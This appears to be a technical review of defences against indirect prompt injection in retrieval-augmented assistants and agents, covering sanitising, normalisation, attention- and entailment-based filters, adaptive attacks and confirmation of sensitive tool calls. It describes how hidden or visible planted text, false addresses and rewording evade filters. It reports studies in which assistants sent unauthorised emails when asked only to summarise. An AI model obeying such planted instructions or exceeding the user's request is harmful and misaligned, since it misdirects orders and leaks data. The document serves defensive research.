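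Cleaning each passage just before the model reads it is too late if the pipeline has already converted the page to plain text, because conversion discards the styling. Even a pipeline that stores HTML can lose the connection between a passage and the rule that hides it. If a hidden container holds three paragraphs and the chunker cuts after the first, the second chunk holds two ordinary-looking paragraphs without the tag that hid them. Tan and colleagues, who were concerned with answer quality, warn that cutting up HTML without regard to its structure produces unreasonable chunks. The same cuts would defeat a visibility filter.

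Hidden words also affect which passages the retriever finds. An attacker could fill an invisible part of the page with terms that buyers search for, and removing those words after retrieval would not undo the page's high rank. Guo and Wei tested planted pages meant to distort the rankings and found that sanitising and normalising beforehand reduced the distortion at every level of planting they tried. In some pipelines a model also writes a summary or keywords for each chunk, and it would read the planted instruction before any buyer asked a question.

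The order of the cleaning steps also matters. NFKC normalisation can turn full-width angle brackets into the ordinary ones that mark HTML tags, so running it after the sanitiser might create tags that the sanitiser never checked. DOMPurify's documentation warns that changing HTML after sanitising it can easily undo the protection.

One drawback of cleaning early is that when developers improve the sanitiser, pages already in the index still reflect the old rules. Developers therefore need to keep the original files so that they can process them again.

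### The OpenRAG-Soc measurements

Guo and Wei's test pipeline, OpenRAG-Soc, measures these operations with real language models. Its 6,200 pages use five carriers: hidden text elements (1,330 pages), text positioned off-screen (1,280), alt text (1,280), ARIA labels (980) and zero-width characters (1,330). Guo and Wei class 3,090 pages as visible variants and 3,110 as hidden or off-screen. They can use the harmless counterparts to separate the effect of a planted instruction from that of retrieving a different page. About 200 more files, in PDF and SVG, test other formats.

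Guo and Wei ran the pages through one retriever that matches words and several that compare vectors. They used Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B to generate the answers. They instructed the models not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, and describe using this prompt in all settings, so the models appear to have had this warning even in the undefended tests.

The first defence was an HTML sanitiser and the second was Unicode normalisation. The third, called attribution gating, required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer, and the system regenerated any sentence without a citation. The table gives the attack success rate for each carrier, and the last column includes attribution gating.

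| Carrier | Undefended | Sanitised | Normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitising roughly halved the average. The 95 percent confidence interval was 10.0 to 16.2 percent with sanitising and 20.3 to 29.2 percent without it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Normalising made a clear difference only to zero-width characters. This is slightly puzzling, because deleting invisible characters from between visible letters would leave the instruction intact. Perhaps the invisible characters held part of the instruction, or the models followed it more readily in its disguised form.

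Guo and Wei name DOMPurify as their sanitiser but do not give its settings. The defaults keep ARIA labels, hidden elements and alt text, so they would produce the ARIA result but not the large falls for hidden elements and alt text. Guo and Wei must have added their own rules, and because they don't report them, another developer can't tell whether the sanitiser deleted all alt text or only some of it. A developer who installed the library unchanged would probably get a worse average than 13.1 percent.

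It is also unclear why 12.3 percent of the attacks in hidden elements still worked after sanitising, since a model can't follow a deleted instruction. The visible variants may be the reason, because the sanitiser was supposed to preserve visible text and the results do not separate visible pages from hidden ones.

The fall to 4.7 percent is partly due to the citation rule. Guo and Wei do not report an attack rate for sanitising and normalising without it, but we can estimate one roughly by taking the lower of the two rates for each carrier in the table. These are 12.3, 9.8, 11.1, 9.3 and 7.8 percent, which average about 10 percent. The citation rule would account for the remaining fall to 4.7. The ARIA row supports this, since neither cleaning step lowered the rate much, but it fell from 9.6 to 5.1 percent once the citation rule was on.

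Guo and Wei ran a second test on 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product documentation to see whether the results held outside artificial posts. They compared the original planted instructions with an adaptive set. Switching to the adaptive set raised the attack success rate from 22.7 to 28.9 percent with no defences, from 19.1 to 22.2 percent with normalising, from 12.0 to 15.8 percent with sanitising alone, and from 4.3 to 5.4 percent with all defences.

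Because all four rates rose, much of the increase seems to come from better-worded instructions rather than a weakness in sanitising. The adaptive attacks appear to have been mainly rewordings. A more obvious option for an attacker who knew that a system stripped hidden text would be to put the instruction in visible text. Guo and Wei leave attackers who know the system's prompts to future work.

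### The cost in time and ranking

The defences added little delay. Without them, the median query took 1,005 milliseconds from start to finish, and 95 percent of queries finished within 2,080 milliseconds. Sanitising raised these times by 31 and 154 milliseconds respectively. Normalising added 5 milliseconds to the median. Guo and Wei also had the model criticise and rewrite its answers on top of all the other defences. This lowered the attack rate by another 0.6 percentage points, added 70 milliseconds and slightly reduced the number of answerable questions.

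Cleaning can also remove words that help the retriever find the right page. Guo and Wei measured this with the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_q}$$

Here rank is the position of the first relevant result for query q. A query scores 1 if that result comes first, a half if it comes second, and 0 if nothing in the top ten is relevant. On clean pages, sanitising and normalising together lowered the average from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. A buyer would be unlikely to notice either change, although two points could matter to a company that answers thousands of questions a day.

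### How far to trust the attack rates

The main limitation of OpenRAG-Soc is its four models, which all date from 2023 or 2024 and three of which are small. The 2 percent rates in the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that newer models resist ordinary planted commands much better, so sanitising would have fewer successful attacks to prevent. The relative effect might still hold, because a deleted instruction can't influence any model. But OpenRAG-Soc can't establish how large the benefit is in 2026.

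A program classified each attack as successful or failed, using pattern checks and a small classifier. Guo and Wei compared its results with labels from three human raters. The program correctly labelled 498 successful attacks and 797 failed ones, missed 62 successes and labelled 43 failures as successes. These counts add up to 1,400 outputs, but Guo and Wei give the sample size as 1,200. The larger total is probably right, because they also report that about 40 percent of the attacks in the sample succeeded, and the 560 successes are 40 percent of 1,400 but 47 percent of 1,200.

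The false alarms have more bearing on the results. There were 43 among 840 failed attacks, a rate of 5.1 percent. If s is the true success rate, r the share of successes that the program recognises and f its false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,r + (1 - s)\,f$$

With a false-alarm rate f of 5.1 percent, the program would report a success rate of 5.1 percent even if no attack had worked. That is slightly more than the 4.7 percent measured with all the defences, so the true rate could be close to zero. However, when people alone scored part of the results, the average rates changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. If the same false-alarm rate had applied to the sanitised runs, their rate should have changed by over three points, so the audited sample probably contained more awkward cases than the main runs. The ranking of the defences looks reliable, but small differences near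 5 percent do not mean much.

### What else cleaning removes

Sanitising can delete information that a buyer needs. If a supplier gives a part number only in a photograph's alt text, removing all alt text deletes the part number along with the planted request. ARIA labels matter less for answering questions, but an agent that operates web pages may need them to tell icon-only buttons apart.

Careless conversion to plain text can also damage tables. A list of bearings might have columns for diameter, load and price, which become a run of unlabelled numbers. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of format by giving Llama 3.1 70B the same web pages in four forms, with 400 questions from each of several collections. On the five collections with short answers, plain text beat raw HTML by between 5.5 and 16 percentage points, because the raw pages were full of clutter. Plain text and their cleaned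 HTML never differed by more than two points, or eight questions, and plain text did better on two of the five. Losing the markup therefore seems to do little harm on general factual questions.

Sanitising probably harms answers more when the information needed is in a table, although the best evidence comes from training models, not from retrieval. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three common programs for turning web pages into text. jusText generally deleted tables, so a purchasing assistant that used it to read a price list might never receive the prices. Trafilatura tried to keep tables but sometimes lost the contents of cells, and Resiliparse kept the text but sometimes merged columns. Models trained on Resiliparse's output correctly answered 11.9 percent of a set of questions about tables, compared with 3.7 percent for Trafilatura and 1.6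 percent for jusText.

Extraction also damages program code. *AICC* (2025) scored how closely extracted code matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.13 and Resiliparse 0.06, while a parser built on a language model scored 0.91. However, that kind of parser would have to process the untrusted page, so an instruction planted there might influence the cleaning.

Screenshots keep a table's layout and leave out text that the browser doesn't render. *PIXELRAG* (2026) tested retrieval from images of Wikipedia pages and argues that models that read images already do better than text-only models on tables and fact boxes. Screenshots would still omit alt text and anything in a panel that a visitor has to open.

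A developer could also keep hidden content and label it. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* found that features such as hidden columns and image alt text each appeared in 2.75 to 16.5 percent of the ordinary Office files it sampled, so deleting them all would affect many honest documents. The paper suggests marking text that the reader never sees, so that the model can give it less weight. The purchasing assistant could then use a part number from the alt text while treating a request to send contracts with suspicion. This works only if the model uses the label as intended, and Ye and colleagues' experiments with role markers give some reason to doubt that it would.

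## Malicious instructions in visible text

The cleaning steps described so far would all leave the false address on the supplier's page. The case for stripping hidden content rests on three premises:

1. Attackers put their instructions in hidden text.
2. A program can identify hidden text.
3. Once the hidden text is gone, a model can safely read the rest.

Programs that render the page can identify hidden text fairly well, though this takes extra time. The claim about where attackers put their instructions is less certain, because the surveys by Khodayari and colleagues and by Unit 42 differ on how common hidden instructions are, and both cover only what attackers have done so far. An attacker who learns that a system strips hidden text can move the instruction into an ordinary paragraph, though a visitor or the site's owner may then notice it.

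Deleting hidden text doesn't remove malicious instructions from the visible text. Visible text can also mislead a model without instructing it, for example, by giving a false address.

### What got past the OpenRAG-Soc defences

Guo and Wei sorted the attacks that still succeeded against their defences into three groups and tested which defence helped most against each group. The last column shows how much that defence reduced the group's attack success rate compared with no defence.

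| Type of failure | Share | Most effective defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in visible body text | 49% | Citation rule | 78% |
| Look-alike or invisible characters in code | 31% | Normalising | 66% |
| User's question resembles the planted task | 20% | Sanitising and citation rule | 61% |

The commands in body text survived because the sanitiser preserves visible text by design. The citation rule probably helped because a model that obeys an unrelated command has little to cite. The rule wouldn't help with the false address, because the assistant would tell the buyer to send the order there and cite the supplier's page, which does give that address.

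Normalising can miss disguised characters in code because the pipeline may preserve code blocks unchanged. A deeper problem is that planted tasks can overlap with users' questions. A buyer who asks how to place an order wants the kind of text that the attacker has written. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, that when the attacker's task matches the user's, prompt injection can amount to disinformation. Many defences then fail because they look for a task that conflicts with the user's.

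These shares cover only the small fraction of attacks that succeeded. If they refer to the runs with all defences on, where 4.7 percent of attacks succeeded, then successful attacks using visible commands made up about 2.3 percent of all attempts. Guo and Wei also chose to make about half their pages visible variants, so the 49 percent is weak evidence of how often real attackers use visible text.

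### Who may instruct the assistant

Suppose the supplier's page already had a sentence telling customers where to send orders, and the attacker changed only the address. The sentence's tags, styling and position do not change. A rule that examines only markup therefore cannot distinguish the two versions, so it will either keep the false address or delete the real one as well.

Filtering text by its wording works little better. Deleting every command would ruin a recipe and strip a bearing manual of its instruction to disconnect the power first. An attacker can also avoid commands by making a false statement, such as that the orders department has a new address.

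Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who may instruct whom. The buyer may tell the assistant what to do. The supplier may tell customers where to send orders, and the buyer will normally want to comply, but the supplier has no right to tell the assistant to open the contracts folder. These permissions are not written on the page, and they can change with the buyer's request. An assistant asked to summarise the page should report the ordering address, while one asked to order however the supplier directs should send the order there.

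Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which was either a claim that the email assistant already had authority to reply or an ordinary request. The user either asked only for a summary or gave permission to reply, and this alone determined whether the assistant should send anything.

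They first gave the emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, and measured the probability that each version would rate an email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than one without. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5. The test was hard for the classifiers because they never saw the user's request and Meta had trained them on cruder attacks.

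Llama 3.3 70B did receive the request. When the user wanted only a summary, it still replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 50 percent of those that didn't. The false claim therefore mattered much less than the model's general failure to stay within its task. SecAlign, a version of the model that Meta had trained to resist injections, did worse, replying to 88 and 85 percent, respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to ignore the typical wording of attacks without teaching it when an action is appropriate.

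### Models that find and delete instructions

Several defences use a second model to remove planted instructions wherever they appear. PromptArmor uses a language model to identify injected passages, then deletes the closest matching text. The second model may itself follow the instructions it reads. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, where a model used to paraphrase documents as a defence carried out the planted task in 82.7 percent of cases.

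*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this weakness to detect instructions. The program gives a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the document and tells it to do whatever the document says. It lets the model generate only one token, which is too little to carry out most tasks, and then examines the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If a planted instruction is driving the output, its tokens should have high weights.

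The program averages the weights within each layer of the model and takes the highest layer average. For token k, with H attention heads (separate sets of weights) in each layer, the score is

$$s_k = \max_{l} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

where a is the weight from head h in layer l. It smooths the scores along the document, merges peaks that are close together, and deletes the highest-scoring group if its score exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several instructions.

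Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks with long documents. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of an attack that combined several common phrasings from between 27 and 97 percent, depending on the task, to at most 1 percent. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds and removed less than one token on average from documents without an attack.

Those clean documents contained few instructions that the task needed. Tool results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, often contain them. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 82 percent of the tasks without PISanitizer and 71 percent with it. Geng and colleagues examined 13 tasks that PISanitizer affected and found that 11 depended on legitimate instructions, such as a bill asking for payment to a particular account. They acknowledge that PISanitizer can't tell whether an instruction is legitimate or detect a false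 claim that contains no instruction. On the supplier's page, it might delete a genuine request to send orders to a certain address but keep a false statement that the address has changed.

SONAR, the system that Datta and colleagues built, compares sentences instead of measuring attention. It uses a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the user's request I and each sentence S in the document, it calculates

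$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I)$$

where the first sentence in each bracket is the starting point, and p with subscript e or c is the probability that it implies or contradicts the second. An ordinary fact should score near zero on both measures, while a sentence that tries to replace the request should have a low a and a high c. The suspicion score is

$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

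where z is the number of standard deviations from the document's own average. SONAR flags sentences whose suspicion score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, along with any sentence that reads like a command. It then deletes these and any neighbouring sentences that also conflict with the request or are closely connected to a flagged one. The last step matters a great deal. Without it, attacks that told the model to disregard its instructions worked 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for the full system.

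Across four types of task, SONAR lowered the average attack success rate from 43.5 to 4.75 percent. The rate was still 15 percent for program code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences. SONAR always deletes at least one sentence if it can, even from a harmless document. On documents with no attack, the average score for completing the user's task fell by about four percentage points across five models.

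Which sentence is removed matters more than the average loss of four points, even if that loss may sound acceptable. A buyer who asks where to send an order, for example, needs the sentence on the page that sounds most like a command, which may be the one removed.

### Comparing the filters

*Self-Study Reconsidered* tested simpler filters. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write questions and answers about documents to train other models. They inserted 17 kinds of instruction into the documents and measured how often six models followed the instructions.

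| Filter | Instructions followed | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Trained text classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| List of phrases and patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |

The simplest method, a phrase list, did best and seems to have removed no legitimate text. The test used 17 fixed instructions, many of them in recognisable forms such as policy notices. A phrase list is well suited to catching these, but attackers can easily evade it by rewording their instructions, as the paraphrases in Barach's CV test showed.

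PromptArmor also did poorly in the other comparisons. In the long-document tests by Geng and colleagues, the attack that combined common phrasings succeeded 24 to 75 percent of the time against PromptArmor, and an attack that used an automated search to find effective wording succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time. Geng and colleagues wrote their own version of PromptArmor because they found no public code, and Datta and colleagues used a fairly small model as the checker, so these results may understate what the original system can do.

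### Attacks designed for the filter

The PISanitizer and SONAR papers both test their own systems against adaptive attacks. The attacks repeated instructions, broke them up with other text, and used automated searches for wording that would score as less suspicious. The attack success rate never exceeded 4 percent for PISanitizer or 2.4 percent for SONAR.

Later papers tested a wider range of defences against adaptive attacks. For *PIArena*, Geng and colleagues, including several of PISanitizer's designers, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text in response to what the defence did. They tested this attack on eight defences, including PISanitizer, and report that it got past many of them. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and found that no existing defence could both withstand it and keep the system useful.

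SONAR appeared after both papers, and its low rates come from attacks its own designers devised. The planted instructions were also only to print a single word, which is unrelated to any normal request. Datta and colleagues found that changing SONAR's thresholds over a wide range did not affect the results, which they consider a strength. The results may equally have stayed the same because the planted sentences were very easy to tell apart from the rest. An instruction closer to the user's own task would be a harder test.

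A more recent filter, *MINE* (2026), deletes passages that seem irrelevant to the request. Its designers tested it against an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and planted two passages on the document's topic. This test is more demanding than those most designers use. The attack succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on short documents and 23.2 percent on long ones, which a purchasing assistant would often have to read.

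### Can an agent always tell?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks are impossible to distinguish from legitimate messages with the information an agent has. Suppose a supplier really has moved and posts its new address. In another case, an attacker posts a false address in the same words. If everything else that the agent can see or check is also the same, it must use the address with the same probability p in both cases. Its two error rates are then linked:

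$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{genuine}) + P(\text{use} \mid \text{false}) = (1 - p) + p = 1$$

An agent that uses the address 90 percent of the time will send 90 percent of orders to the attacker when the address is false. If it uses the address only 10 percent of the time, it will refuse 90 percent of genuine changes. A more intelligent model can't reduce the combined rate of misdirected orders and refused changes, because it has no information that distinguishes a false address from a genuine one.

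The proof applies only if such a pair of cases exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that every system has one. An agent that can check the sender's identity, consult company records or ask the user may be able to tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think indistinguishable pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision, since attackers can keep inventing new circumstances and each check covers only some of them.

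Their experiments suggest that current agents fail well before this limit. A language model wrote emails designed to make an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message when the user had asked only for information. It could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three separate series, and it mostly invented evidence that the user had already agreed. The assistant sent the unauthorised message in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. The same emails, unchanged, worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. The test measured only whether the assistant sent an email, and many such messages would do little harm. A model might be more careful about sending out a folder of contracts.

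Clearer instructions from the user can prevent some failures. In another test, each email thread contained one request that the user had authorised and another, unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 percent of threads, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, neither model wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65 to 12 percent.

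### How well current models resist

One could reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that models are becoming much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 acted as a browser agent, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

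OpenAI's results are similar. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks, which arrive in content from tools, succeeded between 2.94 and 3.77 percent of the time against the three GPT-5.6 models in an August update. Direct attacks on one of them, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded only about 0.05 percent of the time.

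This improvement comes more from training and added safeguards than from size. In experiments by Alimaskina and colleagues, larger models were sometimes worse. When one planted instruction told the model not to write the summary the user wanted, the smallest Qwen3 model obeyed 26 percent of the time and the largest obeyed 95 percent. The small model seems to have been safer mainly because it was less able to carry out the instruction.

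The browser agents had no failures in 129 scenarios, but if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios. Safeguards outside the model may also have contributed to this result. VentureBeat put the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser at 31 percent before safeguards, and The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software.

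Attack success rates also depend heavily on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent of the time with them.

Repeated attempts can make a low rate much less reassuring. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

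$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one strong attack on that older model. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, so attempts are evidently not independent, and some targets resist the attack however often it is repeated. Still, the rate rose more than tenfold over a hundred attempts. An attacker who edits a public page gets many attempts without extra work, because each assistant that reads the page counts as another attempt.

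These tests mostly measure whether a model carries out a task set by the attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed how much the result can change when the attacker alters the apparent circumstances instead, although they tested earlier models and the rates may be lower for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6. A model that ignored every planted command could still carry out its own task, looking up the false address, filling in the order correctly and sending it to the attacker. To catch this, the assistant would have to compare the address with the company's own purchasing records and hold the order for the buyer if they differed.

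## Which actions need confirmation, and what the reviewer is shown

Holding an order for the buyer's approval helps only if the system holds the right actions and shows the buyer what each one will do. People who answer many approval requests tend to read them less carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Developers therefore have to choose which actions justify an interruption instead of having the agent ask before every tool call.

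### What makes an action sensitive

A sensitive action is a tool call whose effects reach outside the system or are hard to undo. Examples are paying an invoice, sending an email and deleting a file. How strict the review should be depends on the call's severity, meaning how much harm it could do if it is wrong. If the worst outcome is trivial, the call may need no review.

A developer should judge severity by what a tool could do as well as what it usually does. The purchasing assistant may mostly send questions about delivery dates, but the tool it uses can also send the contract folder to a stranger. An attacker may influence the recipient and the attachments, so the worst ones the tool would accept matter more than the typical ones.

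Saving a draft email needs no confirmation, because the buyer can delete the draft and nobody else sees it. Sending the email does need confirmation. So does saving the draft in a shared document that the supplier can open, because saving it there already discloses it.

Although a web search changes nothing, it can leak private data because the query leaves the company and cannot be recalled. Microsoft lists tool calls among the ways that private data can leave a system, and gives the example of an application that can write to public code repositories. A search for the dimensions of a standard bearing reveals very little, but a query that includes a confidential price from a contract gives that price to the search company. Whether a search call is sensitive therefore depends on its arguments.

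The guest list is the most important part of a calendar invitation. If the buyer's calendar is private, an entry without guests affects nobody else and is easy to delete. Once the assistant adds the supplier as a guest, the calendar service normally sends the supplier the title, time and notes, and deleting the event later does not undo what the supplier has already read.

An invitation to a colleague is a less clear case, because it depends on what counts as external. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post from the maintainers of a standard for connecting models to tools, "external" might mean anything outside the company's network or anything outside the user's own machine. For the purchasing assistant, the company's network is probably the better boundary. But some contracts may be confidential even within the company, and emailing one to a colleague could still do serious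 harm.

### Where guidance and products draw the line

In 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a new list of the main risks for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranked first and excessive agency third. Excessive agency broadly means giving a model more power to act than its task requires.

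OWASP's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* recommends explicit approval for irreversible or high-impact actions, with a preview of each action before it runs. In its example policy, searching documents and reading files are low risk, writing a file is medium, sending email and running code are high, and deleting database records and transferring funds are critical.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* makes similar distinctions. Read-only operations go ahead without approval and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or a separate channel.

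Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July 2026 specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, partly to prevent data from leaking. Because the standard does not require these measures or prescribe an interface, two compliant applications may ask for confirmation at quite different times.

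Some products require confirmation for broad categories of action. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This rule covers the supplier email and the calendar invitation, but apparently not a web search.

OpenAI gives users more choice, with settings that range from always asking to allowing all actions, according to its *Connected apps on ChatGPT*. The default setting allows low-risk actions, while sensitive ones may require approval or be refused. OpenAI warns that allowing all actions carries elevated risk, and it leaves this option out of the standard settings for whole accounts and workspaces. Company administrators may also have an "Important actions" setting. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says this setting makes ChatGPT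 ask before actions that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. This is close to the test of outside reach, but adds a minimum level of severity.

When ChatGPT asks for confirmation, it may show a card describing the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible answers, which include refusing, allowing the action once and always allowing it. Always allowing it is a standing approval, which covers future actions that nobody has seen yet. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of input, and either excluding higher-risk actions or asking for approval of them again at intervals. For example, a buyer might give standing approval for emails that ask one supplier's known address about deliveries. If the buyer gave standing approval for all email, they would no longer be asked about any email,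 including one that sends out the contracts.

Systems also need a rule for when nobody answers. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that in 2025 an OpenAI agent needed the user's input for tasks such as checking out a shopping basket, but could in some cases carry on if it asked for feedback and got none. Carrying on may be reasonable when the question is which colour to buy. For a sensitive action, silence should count as refusal, and AWS recommends a time limit after which the system normally blocks the operation.

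### Deciding when to ask

The simplest rule is to require confirmation for a fixed list of tools. In OWASP's example, the list contains sending email, running code, writing to a database and deleting files. When the model requests one of these, the application marks the action as pending and waits for the user. A planted instruction can't change the list, and developers can easily check it. But the rule depends only on the tool's name, so it would require confirmation for an email to a colleague but not for a web search containing a contract price.

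Even simple rules need testing. In at least one published copy of OWASP's cheat sheet, the sample code compares the names of the four risk levels alphabetically. "Critical" and "high" come before "low" in the alphabet, so the code would approve a transfer of funds automatically but hold a file write for review.

Under the Model Context Protocol, whoever supplies a tool can describe its risks with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. If the supplier gives no hints, the application is supposed to assume the worst about all four. According to the Model Context Protocol post, applications most often use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation, for example by approving read-only tools automatically and stopping destructive ones. Under that rule the web search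 would run without confirmation, because searching is read-only, although the application could use the hint about outside parties to stop it. A dishonest supplier could also describe a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires applications to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

Another option is to let the model decide which actions need confirmation. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested automated attacks on agents in AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks are designed for agents that act immediately. Models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification first, so the test could not proceed as designed. The paper suggests that training models to seek confirmation for sensitive operations may be an effective defence. A model can consider the whole conversation, so it may detect an odd request that no list covers.

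However, Chen and colleagues only observed this and did not measure how many attacks such questions would prevent. A question also prevents an attack only if the user gives the right answer, and the simulated tasks had no user to reply. More seriously, the model that decides whether to ask has already read the planted text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most successful emails mostly contained invented evidence that the user had agreed, which would give a model a reason not to ask. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, states that only direct instructions from the user count as permission. A model that has learned this principle may still misapply it, and when the model decides whether to ask, nothing outside it stops the call.

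A risk score can take more into account than a list of tools can. AWS suggests combining the type of action and the resource it affects with details of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. AWS warns against relying on a language model for the score if the model has read the same untrusted content, because that content could cause it to give a low score. A model's score can be one input, but the decision should follow fixed rules that also check that score.

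A simple calculation shows what a score should try to estimate. Suppose a call is malicious with probability p and would cost L if it went ahead, and a reviewer would catch it with probability q. If one review costs c in working time, asking is worthwhile when

$$p \, q \, L > c$$

If one order in 10,000 is misdirected and each loses the company $20,000, the expected loss is $2 per order. A review that costs 50 cents is worthwhile if the reviewer would catch at least a quarter of the bad orders. However, this rate is hard to estimate, because attackers choose when and how to act, and past orders are a poor guide to a new attack. The order to the false address might also get a low score, since only the unfamiliar address would stand out. The assistant would send it during working hours, for a normal amount, to what looks like a supplier.

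Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes, so that rules can depend on it. The coarse version marks the whole session. Once the assistant has opened a supplier's page, it needs approval for every later email, even one it could have sent without approval before. The Model Context Protocol post also gives the example of a rule blocking tools that can reach external systems in any session that has accessed private data. That rule would stop the search containing a contract price, which the other automatic triggers could easily miss. Like Willison's warning about combining tools, it treats risk as a property of the whole session.

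The purchasing assistant reads outside pages in almost every task, so marking whole sessions would make it ask for confirmation almost every time. The application could instead mark individual values, such as an address copied from a web page but not one the buyer typed, and ask only if a marked value ended up in a sensitive place, such as the recipient field. But the model may paraphrase or combine what it reads, and then the application can't easily tell where a sentence came from. Addresses and amounts are easier to trace because the application can look for an exact match.

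Standard labels for this kind of tracking were still under discussion in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI had drafted one proposal after finding gaps in their own systems. In the meantime, the purchasing assistant could use fixed rules for outgoing email, payments and searches containing text from contracts, and require stricter review when a recipient's address came from a web page. Questions from the model would be useful alongside these rules but would not replace them.

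### From a proposed call to a sent email

Suppose the assistant has read the supplier's page and wants to send the order for bearings. A sound confirmation would work as follows.

1. The model writes a tool call containing the recipient, subject, text and any attachments.
2. The application intercepts the call before it reaches the email service. Its rules classify an email to an outside address as sensitive.
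3. The application saves an exact copy of the call and pauses the agent.
4. If the call refers to the recipient by a contact name, the application looks up the address. It shows the buyer the actual address, the text and the attachments.
5. The buyer approves or refuses. If the time limit passes without an answer, the application treats this as a refusal.
6. After an approval, the application compares the email it is about to send with the version the buyer saw. It sends the email once if they match, and stops if anything has changed.
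7. The application records who decided, when and what, and returns the outcome to the model.

AWS's Bedrock service for building agents can pause before a function runs and return the function's name and inputs to the application, which shows them to the user for approval. It can also hand the whole call to the application, which can then check, change or reject it. If the application changes a call after the user has approved it, it should ask for approval again.

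One company can ask the user to confirm an action that another company executes. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that when a user confirms a supported financial transaction, such as a trade, the financial provider executes it. The details therefore have to stay the same between the first company's confirmation screen and the second company's system.

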